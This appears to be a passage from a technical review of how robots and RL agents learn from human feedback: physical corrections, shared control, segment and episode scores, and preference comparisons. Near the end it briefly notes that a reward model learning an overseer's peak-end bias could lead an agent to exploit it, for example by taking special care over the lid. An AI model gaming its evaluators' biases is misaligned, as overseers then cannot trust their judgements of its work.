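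Sometimes a person can't fix one problem without briefly causing another. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag to the wrong place. A person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm in the right direction squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the second arm the same way restores its shape. If the robot interprets the first push on its own, it will infer that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

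Li and colleagues' method scores the whole sequence. If ξ_i is the trajectory after push i, a_i is the force of that push and there have been K pushes, the score for an objective θ is

D(θ) = Σ d^(K−i) · R(ξ_i; θ) − γ · Σ ‖a_i‖².

The factor d reduces the influence of earlier pushes, and γ sets the penalty on effort. The method compares D(θ) with D*(θ), the best score any sequence of K pushes could have achieved under that objective. The likelihood of the observed pushes is approximately exp(D(θ) − D*(θ)).

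This comparison explains the brief squeeze. If the bag's shape matters, even the best sequence distorts it a little, so the squeeze is only weak evidence against that objective. If the shape doesn't matter, the person wasted effort by restoring it. Finding D* is slow, so the robot has to calculate it in advance for a set of candidate objectives.

Nine people corrected two real arms in five episodes each, and the robot had to identify the right objective out of three:

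| How the robot interpreted the pushes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Together, as a sequence | 82% |
| Only by the final trajectory | 53% |
| Separately | 31% |

Treating the pushes separately was no better than random guessing, which would be right 33% of the time. In a browser simulation with 15 people, the final trajectory was about as informative as the sequence when people had only one robot to correct. It was much less informative with two robots, because people couldn't fix everything. These tests measured whether the robot identified the objective, not whether people needed fewer or lighter pushes.

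### Learning when to help and when to let go

Shared control can also continue throughout a task. Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022), in *SARI*, designed a system for people who use a joystick to control a robot arm on their wheelchair. Many of their tasks recur, such as opening the fridge, so the robot can gradually learn to help. The arm's movement is a blend of both inputs:

a = β · a_R + (1 − β) · a_H,

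where a_R is the robot's action, a_H is the user's, and β is between 0 and 1. At β = 0 the user has full control.

SARI (Shared Autonomy across Repeated Interaction) uses one neural network to recognise the task from the user's inputs and another to choose a_R by imitating what the user did in similar situations. The first network ignores the robot's own actions, because otherwise the robot could treat its own movement towards the fridge as evidence that the user wanted the fridge. A third network sets β. It learns to tell recorded behaviour from randomly distorted versions of it, and gives control back to the user when the current behaviour looks unfamiliar. The system adds each interaction to its data and retrains between interactions.

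The robot may still help with the wrong task while its confidence is high. Suppose the user wants to reach g* but the robot steers towards g, and each input is proportional to the remaining distance. The two inputs cancel out, and the arm settles, at a distance of β · |g − g*| from the user's goal, where β is the robot's share of control. If the goals are 20 cm apart and the designer limits β to 0.6, the arm can miss by 12 cm. A lower limit reduces the error but leaves more work for the user. The hardest case is a new goal close to an old one, because when the goals are far apart, the user's inputs are unfamiliar to the robot and β falls.

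In a study with ten people, Jonnavittula and colleagues measured effort as the share of task time the user spent steering. For goals the robot already knew, SARI reduced effort about as much as a method that had the goals' exact positions. Participants also did two new tasks, reaching for a cup and opening a drawer, nine times each, and the system retrained after every three attempts. After six attempts, opening the drawer took significantly less effort than without help. Learning the new tasks didn't make the robot noticeably worse at the old ones.

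Ten other people used SARI and an earlier learning method, CASA, to drop a lemon into a pan, pour soup and stir. On familiar tasks, people using SARI spent less of the time steering, and the robot worked against them less often. On unfamiliar tasks, CASA misidentified what people were doing as a task it had learned and slowed them down, while SARI returned control to them. Nine of the ten preferred SARI. Both systems had been trained on expert demonstrations, so this study tested how well they helped people more than how well they learned from ordinary users. In a one-hour pilot, SARI also reduced steering time for a disabled person who regularly uses a robot arm.

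SARI's help got worse as the number of skills grew to eight, probably because different skills pass through similar states. When the robot helps well, users may trust it and let go of the joystick, and a system that copies their inputs could then learn to do nothing. Jonnavittula and colleagues suggest storing only interactions in which the user corrects the robot.

As *BlenDAgger* (2026) points out, earlier work on blended control, including SARI, did not test whether it teaches a robot to work alone faster than takeovers do. *BlenDAgger* uses blended control to collect corrections for imitation learning, and adjusts the blend according to the policy's confidence and how similar the human's and robot's actions are.

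### Ordinary drivers

The dissertation *Teaching Robots using Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) presents SARI as a method for cases with good demonstrations and plenty of corrections, but ordinary drivers may provide neither. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that controls a car's speed. Drivers can override it with the pedals or change its set speed, so control is not blended, but the interventions are often short.

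The group's earlier research found that drivers intervene consistently in particular places, such as a few bends on their commute, but not in all similar places. The new system therefore changes the car's speed only where the driver intervened. A method that inferred a general objective might instead make the car faster in every bend because the driver sped up in one.

After each drive, the system adjusts its speed profile for the route:

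1. It stretches each pedal intervention backwards by half its length, up to a limit of 3 seconds, because drivers react late. An intervention from 400 m to 500 m would then start at 350 m.
2. It smooths the join between the intervention and the driving before it.
3. It averages the result with its own planned speed, because drivers overreact. If the system planned 60 km/h and the driver went at 80, the new speed is 70.

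Changes to the set speed go into the profile without averaging.

Schwager and colleagues tested the system in a moving simulator with 43 regular users of driver assistance. Participants drove a 4.5 km country road with the standard system and then with the learning one. On average, they intervened during 54.7% of the driving time with the standard system and 23.0% with the learning one. Pedal interventions alone fell from 22.3% to 12.0% of the driving time. Average satisfaction with the system rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and satisfaction with its speed rose from 3.06 to 4.14.

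Everyone used the standard system first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Unlike the standard system, the learning system also saved changes to the set speed. The researchers counted only new changes, so some of the reduction comes simply from saving that setting.

The system also learned from accidental interventions, and affected drivers found the results difficult and irritating to correct. Schwager and colleagues recommend classifying the reasons for interventions and changing the speed only where a driver intervenes consistently over several drives. This would filter out accidental interventions, but drivers would have to repeat a correction before the system learned from it.

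## Assigning credit when one judgement covers many steps

A push or takeover happens at a particular moment, which gives the learner some idea where to look for the mistake, but a mark for a whole episode does not. A pass/fail mark carries at most one bit of information, and identifying one faulty move among 100 takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so the learner needs at least seven marks to find the fault. Predictable marks carry less information, so the learner needs more of them. When nine runs in ten pass, each mark carries about 0.47 bits on average, and the minimum rises to 15.

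Seven marks are enough to find the fault only in an ideal case, where exactly one of the 100 moves is faulty and the robot can repeat the run with known good moves in place of any of its own. It first replaces moves 1 to 50. If the run now passes, the fault was in that half, and the next run can split that half again. Real robots don't have known good moves to substitute, but they can still learn which moves mattered by comparing episodes that differ in only some moves.

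### Step values from episode scores

Suppose the overseer scores each run by the sum of the values of its moves. The lunch-box robot makes only two choices: whether to grip the cup by the rim or the body, and whether to press the lid down gently or hard.

| Grip | Lid | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Gentle | 10 |
| Rim | Gentle | 4 |
| Body | Hard | 7 |
| Rim | Hard | 1 |

The rim grip lowers the score by 6 points however the robot closes the lid, and pressing hard lowers it by 3, although nobody scored either move separately. The robot can't work out the value of the body grip from these scores, since 7 points for the grip and 3 for the lid would fit as well as 5 and 5. It doesn't need to, because every run contains one grip and one closing of the lid, so only the differences between the options affect what it should do. But if the robot had only ever used the rim grip and the hard press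 together, it couldn't have divided the loss of 9 points between them.

With noisy scores and many choices, the learner can use least squares. Let φᵢ count how often each pair of state and action occurs in run i, let Rᵢ be the run's score, and let θ contain the unknown value of each pair. The learner picks the θ that minimises

Σ (Rᵢ − φᵢ · θ)².

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor analysed this kind of learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2021). The usual measure is regret, the total reward the agent loses during training compared with the best policy. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) reports that Efroni and colleagues proved regret need only grow in proportion to HkA√T over T episodes, with k states at each step and A actions. The algorithm that achieves this is too slow to use, but faster ones also have regret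 polynomial in H, k and A.

These results assume that the learner has a record of its states and actions in each run. Zhuo and colleagues studied a learner that gets only the score. They found that its regret is at least A^(H/2) · √T in some problems with only two states per step. With two actions, the first factor is about 1,000 for 20 steps and about 10¹⁵ for 100. So although someone can score a lunch box just by looking inside it, the robot needs its own recording of the run to make good use of the score.

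### One judgement per segment

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide each episode into m equal segments and give the agent feedback at the end of each one. When m = 1, the agent gets one rating for the whole episode, and when m = H, the number of steps in the episode, it gets a mark for every step. They found that the benefit of shorter segments depends on whether the feedback is a number or a pass/fail mark.

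#### Scores

In the first version, the agent sees the sum of the rewards in each segment, plus a random error from every step. Using more segments barely helps. For K episodes, S states and A actions, the best guarantee is proportional to SA√(HK) and the lower bound to √(SAHK), ignoring logarithmic factors, and neither depends on the number of segments, m.

Suppose each step adds an independent error with variance 1. A single score for 100 steps then has an error variance of 100. If the run is scored in ten equal segments, each score has an error variance of 10, but their sum, which the robot uses to judge the whole run, still has a variance of 100. The robot is trying to find the policy with the best total, so it doesn't need an accurate value for every step.

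In a small test with three states and 100-step episodes, regret stayed almost the same for small m and fell slightly for large m. The two bounds differ by a factor of √(SA), so shorter segments could still help somewhat in problems with many states.

#### Pass/fail marks

In the second version, each segment passes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is its total reward. If each step's reward lies between −r_max and r_max, regret grows with

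exp(H · r_max / 2m),

and Du and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth. For H · r_max = 10, the factor is about 148 with one segment, 3.5 with four and 1.6 with ten.

This happens because the total for a long segment can be so high that improving the policy hardly changes the probability of a pass. Suppose a better policy raises the total for a whole run from 9 to 10. The probability of a pass rises from 99.988% to 99.995%, or about one extra pass in 13,000 runs. If the run is split into ten equal segments, each segment's total rises from 0.9 to 1.0 and its probability of a pass rises from 71% to 73%, or about one extra passed segment in every five runs. The same problem occurs with very bad runs, because a robot that always fails gets the same marks whether or not it is improving.

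Shorter segments have a cost too. Every mark has its own randomness, and the lower bound on regret also contains a factor of √m. To bring the average loss per run below a given target, the number of runs has to grow with the square of these factors, m · exp(H · r_max / m). If learning followed the lower bound exactly, the relative amounts of data for H · r_max = 10 would be:

| Segments per run | Exponential factor | Runs | Marks |
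|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 49 | 195 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 27 | 272 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 111 | 11,000 |

Ten segments need the fewest runs, but four need fewer marks, which matters more if the overseer's time is the main constraint. These worst-case figures omit constants, so they only roughly indicate the best number of segments. In a simulation with nine states, 100-step episodes and H · r_max = 50, regret fell rapidly as the number of segments rose.

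The formula also assumes a fixed standard, under which a segment with a total of 0 always has a 50% chance of passing. An overseer who raises the standard as the robot improves, like the people who trained the virtual dog, would keep the probability of a pass in the range where it still changes with the total. Asking which of two similar runs was better has the same effect, since the answer depends on the difference between their totals.

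Du and colleagues use the marks as evidence about the rewards, and the agent tries to maximise the total reward. In Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), the agent instead tries to maximise the probability of a pass. The best policy may then depend on how the run has gone so far. For example, a risk late in a run may be worth taking if the run is about to fail but not if it is likely to pass.

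#### Larger problems and unequal segments

A table of values for every state and action is impractical for a robot with a camera. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead assume that rewards are a weighted sum of d known features, much like the objectives that robots infer from pushes. The same pattern holds. Pass/fail marks lead to the factor exp(H · r_max / 2m). For scores, when the agent knows how its actions change the state, the upper and lower bounds are both proportional to d√(HK), apart from logarithmic factors, which closes the gap between the earlier bounds.

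Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm look at a finished run and choose where to cut it before asking for pass/fail marks. Equal segments gave the best guarantee. The bound contains the square root of a sum with one term per segment, and each term grows exponentially with the segment's length. For H · r_max = 10, two segments of 50 moves give a sum of about 300, while segments of 90 and 10 give about 8,100. Choosing cuts based on the run's features improved the bound only by logarithmic factors. However, the analysis assumes that people can judge any stretch equally well, and "Is the cup in the box?" is surely easier to answer than "Were moves 38 to 62 good?"

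### Recorded data

So far, the agent has collected its own data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider an agent that has to learn from existing recordings, each with only a total reward. Their method turns these totals into step rewards:

1. Split the recorded runs into two halves.
2. In the first half, find the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, using least squares.
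3. Use these estimates to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half.
4. Train a policy on the second half with any algorithm that needs step rewards.

For n runs and total rewards between 0 and 1, filling in the rewards adds an error of at most about

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n),

where R is the set of candidate reward functions, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and C measures coverage. To find C, compare how often a policy takes each action in each state with how often the recordings contain it, and take the largest ratio.

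Suppose the recorded robot chose at random between two options at each of 100 moves, and the new policy always takes the first option. At each move, each option appears in half of the runs, so C = 2. But the new policy's exact sequence would appear only once in about 10³⁰ runs. Jia and colleagues prove that learning from totals depends on C, so totals are as good as step rewards up to polynomial factors in H. Many researchers had expected it to depend on the much larger ratio for whole sequences.

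In this example, if the estimates overrated the first option at move 38, they would overrate the half of the runs that contain it, because the other moves vary independently. The theorem extends the result to tasks where earlier moves affect later states.

#### The price of a single score

A polynomial number of runs can still be large. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out the number more exactly. If each step is worth up to one point, an agent needs about H⁴ · C/ε² scored runs to come within ε points of the best policy. With H = 100, C = 2 and ε = 10, that is 2 million runs, leaving out constants and logarithms. Some problems require this order of growth even with only two actions and deterministic state changes. Ren and Xie found that giving one score per run, instead of a reward at each step, multiplies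 the number of runs needed by a factor of H.

This seems to contradict Du and colleagues, who found that finer scores barely help, but the two papers model errors differently. In Du and colleagues' model, 100 independent step errors largely cancel, so an episode score is typically off by about 10 points. Ren and Xie require only that the score lies between 0 and H and is right on average, so it can easily be off by 50. Finer scores therefore help more when the error in a person's score grows in proportion to the number of steps it covers than when it grows with the square root of that number.

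Ren and Xie's algorithm also needs less coverage. The four-step method works only if the recordings cover every policy the agent might choose, because a reward estimate could be badly wrong for behaviour the recordings rarely contain. Ren and Xie's algorithm evaluates each candidate policy under the least favourable rewards that fit the data reasonably well, so the recordings need to cover only the best policy. The algorithm also works with comparisons between pairs of runs, and the dependence on H and C is the same.

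### An exponential gap in two steps

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) seems to prove the opposite of the result for recorded data. It describes a set of two-step problems in which an agent that sees the reward for each step needs about d²/ε² episodes, where d is the number of unknown weights in the reward. If the agent sees only the total reward, the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with d. Doubling d quadruples the first number and roughly squares the second.

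The total can hide a pattern that is clear in the step rewards. For example, if an action raises the reward at the first step and lowers it by the same amount at the second, the total doesn't change. In Chen and colleagues' problems, learning from totals is as hard as finding the peak of a function that is flat almost everywhere, because the agent gets no sign that it is getting closer until it has almost found the right action.

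Chen and colleagues also prove that agents that collect their own data, rather than learning from recordings, can learn efficiently from totals if the problem has good coverability. This means that some fixed mixture of states and actions would cover every policy reasonably well. Under this condition, learning from totals takes only about a factor of H more data than learning from step rewards.

The two theorems are compatible because learning depends on different things in each. Jia and colleagues assume that the recordings contain everything the new policy might do, so the learner only has to divide up the totals. The two-step problems have too many possible actions for any reasonable amount of data to cover. An agent with step rewards can still succeed because the rewards follow a simple formula, so it can work out the value of every action from a few. The totals don't preserve that formula.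 A designer therefore has to ask whether the data cover the good behaviour or the agent has to extrapolate to it.

The four-step method can also fail when an agent first fits step rewards and then uses them to explore. A wrong estimate may keep the agent away from the states that would correct the error, and it may never learn. Chen and colleagues' algorithm instead chooses the rewards and the value estimates together, favouring the most optimistic combination that fits the data. It then follows the new policy for the first h steps of a run and a fixed reference policy for the rest, with a separate run for each h from 1 to H. These runs help show what each part of the new policy contributes.

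### When every step has to be right

All these guarantees for scores assume that the value of an episode is a sum. In some tasks, as with a combination lock, one wrong choice makes the whole attempt fail. Ren and Xie prove that learning such a task from recorded outcomes can take on the order of 2^H runs, even with good coverage and no randomness in how the state changes.

Suppose the recordings are the same as before, with a random choice between two options at each of 100 moves, but a run passes only if all 100 choices are right. Coverage is still C = 2, because each right choice appears in half of the runs. But only about one run in 10³⁰ passes, so the learner will almost certainly see only failures. If the overseer marked every move right or wrong, a single run would be enough to identify all the right choices, since the other option must be right wherever a move is marked wrong.

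In most real tasks, some mistakes ruin the result and others only make it worse. A lunch box with a badly placed cup may still be worth something, but one with yoghurt all over the sandwich isn't worth anything. An overseer who gives partial credit, such as one point for each item packed properly, lets the robot improve before it can do everything right.

A robot trained to collect as many good step marks as possible can still make a mistake in most runs. Emadi (2026) points out in *The Critical Horizon* that a robot with 99% accuracy per step completes a faultless 100-step run only about 37% of the time. Training directly on the probability of a faultless run is difficult at first, because the learning signal shrinks with p^(H−1), where p is the accuracy per step and H is the number of steps. At 95% accuracy over 100 steps, that factor is about 0.006. Emadi suggests starting with the number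 of correct steps and gradually giving more weight to faultless runs.

### Checks at intervals

An overseer can also check the work at a few points during a run. Emadi analyses where these checks should go, using a model in which the effects of an early mistake gradually fade. For instance, after the overseer rescues a tipped cup, the finished lunch box may look like any other, so a final pass is weak evidence about the original grip.

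Let η be the largest share of the statistical difference between a good and a bad step that can survive each later step, and let Δ² be the size of that difference at the start. If the next check comes g steps later, then telling a good step from a bad one takes at least about

1 / (η^g · Δ²)

runs, apart from a factor for the acceptable error rate. With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, judging the start of a 100-move run from the final result takes at least 380,000 runs. One check halfway reduces this to about 1,900, and checks after moves 25, 50 and 75 reduce it to about 140.

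The longest gap between checks determines the worst case, so checks should be evenly spaced if effects fade at the same rate throughout. Otherwise, each check should come as late as the available number of runs allows, which puts more checks where effects fade quickly. In the lunch-box task, it would make sense to check the contents just before the lid hides them.

Repeating a run many times from the same point doesn't replace these checks. The repeats share whatever went wrong earlier, so their results are correlated. The formula for overlapping steps in a takeover therefore applies too. With a correlation of 0.2, 500 repeats give about as much information as five independent ones.

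Emadi notes that coverage in this setting gets exponentially worse with the horizon, so Jia and colleagues' theorem doesn't mean that learning from the final result takes little data. But the bound concerns identifying a bad step, and a robot doesn't always need to do that to learn a good policy. If a mistake hardly affects the final result, a robot that fails to notice it may lose little. The exception is a mistake that starts to matter once the robot improves. In the combination lock, the right first choice makes almost no difference while the later choices are random, but it decides the result once the later choices are right.

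### How human error could change the answer

None of these results shows which unit a person should judge, mainly because they don't include how human error varies with the unit. Du and colleagues use the same curve for a pass on 5 moves as for a pass on 100. Emadi assumes in the main results that a check reports the state correctly, and treats mistaken checks only as an extension. Neither model accounts for a person who can reliably recognise a well-packed box but not a good wrist movement.

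Guo's (2026) thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, does consider wrong labels. The task is to learn a verifier, a program that judges whether a chain of n reasoning steps leads to the right answer. Guo argues that learning from final answers takes about n/ln n times as many examples as learning from step labels (about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps), provided chains with different steps can reach the same answers. This is compatible with Jia and colleagues' result, which allows polynomial gaps. However, the two error bounds Guo combines differ only in their logarithms, so they don't establish a gap this large on their own.

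The correction for wrong labels is useful even if the size of the gap is uncertain. If step labels are wrong with probability q, Guo multiplies their advantage by (1 − 2q)². At q = 0.3 this factor is 0.16, which would reduce an advantage of 6.7 to about 1.1. The factor also allows a rough comparison between units. If an overseer misjudges 5% of subgoals but 30% of single moves, a subgoal mark counts for 0.81 of a perfect mark and a move mark for only 0.16. The overseer would then need about five times as many move marks to provide as much reliable evidence.

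The correction assumes that errors are random, so it doesn't cover consistent ones, such as marks that always come too late.

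## How people judge segments and whole episodes

The theory of segment and episode feedback treats a person's judgement as the sum of step rewards plus some error. But someone watching a robot may judge something else, such as whether it is getting closer to its goal. What people judge, and how often they get it wrong, affects how much behaviour a designer should show them at a time.

### Learning from comparisons

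People find it hard to give consistent scores, but they can often tell which of two clips is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such comparisons to train neural networks on much harder tasks than before, and most later work on preference learning follows their method:

1. The agent acts, and the algorithm cuts pairs of short clips from its runs.
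2. A person picks the better clip, calls a tie or says they can't tell.
3. A reward model, which gives every step a reward, learns to predict these answers.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise the predicted rewards.

All four steps run at the same time, so people keep judging new behaviour. When the researchers instead collected every comparison at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and its rallies continued indefinitely.

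The reward model makes its predictions with the Bradley–Terry formula, the same one that LfDI uses to compare the costs of two segments. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards in the two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Chess predictions similarly depend on the difference between two players' ratings. If the step rewards sum to 3 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the formula gives the first an 88% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the step rewards to make people's answers as probable as possible. As with LfDI, nobody has to point to the rim grip in the lunch-box task.

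People also make careless mistakes on obvious pairs. If the sums differ by 10, the formula gives the wrong answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so one mistake could badly distort the rewards. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so neither answer ever has a probability below 5%.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning from the true reward on a set of simulated robot tasks. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, using 900 comparisons and no hand-written reward function.

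#### Longer clips help per comparison, shorter ones per frame

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people took three to five seconds to compare clips that lasted one to two seconds. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. This makes sense because an answer, like a pass/fail mark, carries at most one bit however much the person has watched.

Very short clips didn't save much time, since people needed a while just to understand what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time to answer rose steadily with the length of the clip, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. In tests on the robot tasks with a program as the judge, single frames led to much worse results than clips for the same number of comparisons.

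In earlier experiments by other researchers, people compared whole runs. Using short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time, although their tasks were also different. In the game Q*bert, however, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because the clips were confusing.

### Adding up rewards or judging choices

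The Bradley–Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues used it, assumes that people compare segments by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each segment. The instructions encouraged this by telling people to judge only what happened in the clip, not how the agent had got there. But in the racing game Enduro, people tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, even before the agent passed it. The agent learned more from these judgements than from the game's own rewards.

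Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge regret instead, meaning how far each choice fell short of the best one. Let V*(s) be the highest expected total reward the agent could get from state s, and Q*(s, a) the highest it could get after taking action a there. The regret of a segment is the sum of

V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

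over its steps. It is zero if every choice was the best available. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, with minus the regret in place of the sum of rewards.

Suppose the lunch-box robot loses one point for every move until the yoghurt cup is in the box, and the cup is ten moves away. One clip shows two moves towards the box, and another shows two moves away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose between them at random.

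After the first clip, the cup is eight moves away, so the robot can still finish in ten moves and its regret is 0. After the second, the cup is twelve moves away, so the robot needs at least 14 moves in total and its regret is 4. The regret model gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

The two models also differ when the robot gets lucky. If it grips the cup by the rim and the cup happens not to tip, the partial return is as high as for a good grip, but the regret is higher. So a judge who thinks in terms of regret could, in principle, blame the grip at move 38 after seeing a clip that ends before the cup tips at move 44. But the judge would have to recognise the bad grip, which the overseer in the lunch-box example didn't.

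#### What people's answers looked like

Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people, who watched three-move clips of a delivery van on a grid. The participants first learned that an ordinary move cost $1, reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50.

The regret model predicted the answers best, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 56%, 54% and 50% for the answer people chose, so both models leave a lot unexplained. Allowing for random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, made no difference to either model.

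The researchers also fitted a model that could weigh three quantities freely:

| Model | Rewards in the clip | Value of the final state | Value of the starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Best fit to people's answers | 1 | 0.94 | −0.53 |

People gave almost as much weight to the van's position at the end of a clip as to what happened during the clip. They adjusted for a good or bad starting position only about half as much as the regret model predicts. Knox and colleagues suspect that instructions and interface design can shift people towards one way of judging or the other.

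An algorithm that assumes the wrong kind of judgement can learn very bad behaviour. The regret model produced a nearly optimal policy from the first 1,437 comparisons, but the partial-return model produced one that did worse than driving at random. The two clips in a pair always had the same number of moves, so adding a constant to the reward for every move didn't change which clip had the higher total. Under the partial-return model, the comparisons therefore fit a reward in which each move cost a dollar as well as one in which it earned a dollar, and if moves earn money, the van should never arrive. Both models learned to drive well after the researchers added comparisons that included clips in which the delivery ended early.

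### How long a segment should be

Knox and colleagues tested segments of 1 to 20 moves on 30 random grids. A program generated the preferences using either the partial-return or the regret model, and the algorithm used the same model to learn from them.

With partial return, longer segments clearly helped. The rank correlation between length and performance was 0.80 when the program always chose the better segment and 0.51 when it sometimes chose the worse one. With regret, length had little effect. Regret and partial return performed about equally well with 20-move segments, but regret usually did better than partial return when segments were shorter.

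This is probably because a short segment often ends before the consequences of an action appear. Partial return leaves out those later consequences, whereas regret includes them even for a single move. However, the tests compared equal numbers of answers, and a person would take longer to watch 20 moves than one.

#### A judge who forecasts

The regret model requires people to know the best possible behaviour, which they often don't. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) assumes only that people can guess how the agent they are watching will behave next. In its model, a person adds the rewards seen in the segment to a forecast of the rewards that will follow if the agent keeps behaving as it does now. The forecast can be wrong by up to ν.

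Suppose the judge watches N steps in total, in segments of length L. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor. If the algorithm estimates the policy's value by averaging the judged values of the segments, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error is at most

√(L · log(2/δ) / N) / (1 − γ) + γ^(L−1) · ν.

The first term grows with L because the same viewing time covers fewer segments when they are longer. The second term shrinks because the judge sees more of the rewards in a longer segment and has to forecast less.

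With γ = 0.9, total rewards lie between 0 and 10. If ν = 2, N = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2.06 for single steps, 0.42 for segments of 40 steps and 0.86 for segments of 200. Nearly all the error for single steps comes from the forecast, so viewing more of them would barely reduce it. The bound is lowest for segments of about 36 steps. If the judge has time for only 10,000 steps, the best segment length falls to about 24 steps.

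The bound also helps explain the results of Knox and colleagues. Their simulated regret judge used the exact value of each action, which is like having ν = 0, so long segments were unnecessary. A judge who considers only partial return makes no forecast, which is like having a very large ν. The best segment length for people therefore depends on how well they can foresee the results of what they see. For example, most people can see where a van is heading, but few could tell from a robot's grip that a cup will tip six moves later.

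#### Tests with simulated judges

SP3O (Segment Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a policy directly on comparisons of segments, without a reward model. Assmus and colleagues tested it on three simulated robot bodies against three methods that compare whole runs. They showed the judge no more steps for SP3O than the two strongest of these methods would require, so that SP3O wouldn't benefit from the judge seeing more.

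As episodes got longer, SP3O's average reward per step stayed level or rose, while the other three methods' results mostly got worse. In the longest episodes, SP3O beat all three on every body with at least one of its segment lengths (5, 20 and 50 steps). In a separate test on one body, the best segment length rose as the judge viewed more steps, as the bound predicts.

The researchers also trained a language model to write less toxic text. SP3O compared single sentences, while the two other methods compared whole passages. When passages were limited to 64 tokens (words or parts of words), SP3O did better than one of these methods and about as well as the other. When the limit was 128 or 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity faster than it had at 64, while the other two methods took longer.

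All the judges in these experiments were simulated. The judge for the robots had access to the true rewards, and its forecast used the rewards that the robot went on to collect. The experiments therefore don't show how well people forecast. This judge also compared each pair of segments 50 times so that the algorithm could estimate how much better one was than the other. People would have to give just as many answers. The language-model experiment needed only one answer per pair, but a program that detects toxic text gave that answer.

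### What makes judgements less reliable

In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) measured how often people choose the segment with the higher true return. The researchers themselves labelled pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots, with 60 pairs for each size of difference between the returns. They made more errors as the returns got closer. They knew the tasks well, so people with less experience might make more mistakes.

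The Bradley–Terry formula allows for this, since it predicts nearly random answers when two sums are close. But some algorithms choose pairs in a way that makes the problem worse. To get the most from each answer, they train several reward models and select the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. Mu and colleagues show that, if each model's estimates vary randomly around the true returns, this rule favours pairs with similar returns. An overseer could then spend most of their time on the hardest questions.

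S-EPOA first teaches the agent distinct skills without feedback. It then gives priority to pairs of clips that show different skills with different expected returns, and also considers the models' disagreement. The researchers tested it with a simulated judge that answered at random when two runs were too similar. On a running task with a two-legged robot, the share of pairs this judge could tell apart rose from 24% to 46%. On two tasks with a four-legged robot, it rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points. In a small test with people, S-EPOA's pairs were also easier to tell apart than those chosen by three other methods.

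The length of a segment could affect these errors too. If the rewards for different steps vary independently, the typical gap between two clips' total rewards doubles when the clips are four times as long, so the better clip should be easier to identify. Mu and colleagues used only one clip length, so their test can't confirm this.

#### Order and memory

The order of events can affect how people judge longer stretches. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) points out that people watch a run from beginning to end, so what they have already seen may influence how they judge the next step. One known bias is the peak-end rule, the tendency to remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its ending. An overseer might rate a run highly because the robot closed the lid neatly, even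 though it handled the cup badly.

Earlier events can also matter for good reasons. In one task that Early and colleagues designed, a treasure is worth something only if the agent has already collected a key. A person who sees only a clip of the agent reaching the treasure can't tell whether the agent has the key, and a reward model that scores each step separately lacks the same information.

Their solution is a reward model with a memory, R(s, a, h), where h summarises the run so far. They trained it on the total scores of whole runs and found that it could recover rewards that depended on earlier events. A program supplied the scores, so the experiments didn't test whether the model can learn a person's biases. If it did, the agent might learn to exploit those biases, for example by taking special care over the lid.

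### Marking progress within an episode

Whole episodes can be too different to compare. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) trained agents to follow spoken-style instructions and answer questions in a simulated house. Each five-minute episode had a different arrangement of rooms and objects, a different conversation and different tasks. It wouldn't make much sense to ask whether an agent did better at fetching a cup in one episode than at counting chairs in another.

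The team instead asked people to compare moments within one episode by watching a recording and clicking wherever the agent made clear progress towards its current goal or moved away from it. If the instruction was to put a tissue roll on the bathtub, picking up the roll got a positive mark and dropping it on the floor got a negative one. People gave about 14 marks per episode, or one every 21 seconds. The team collected 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes.

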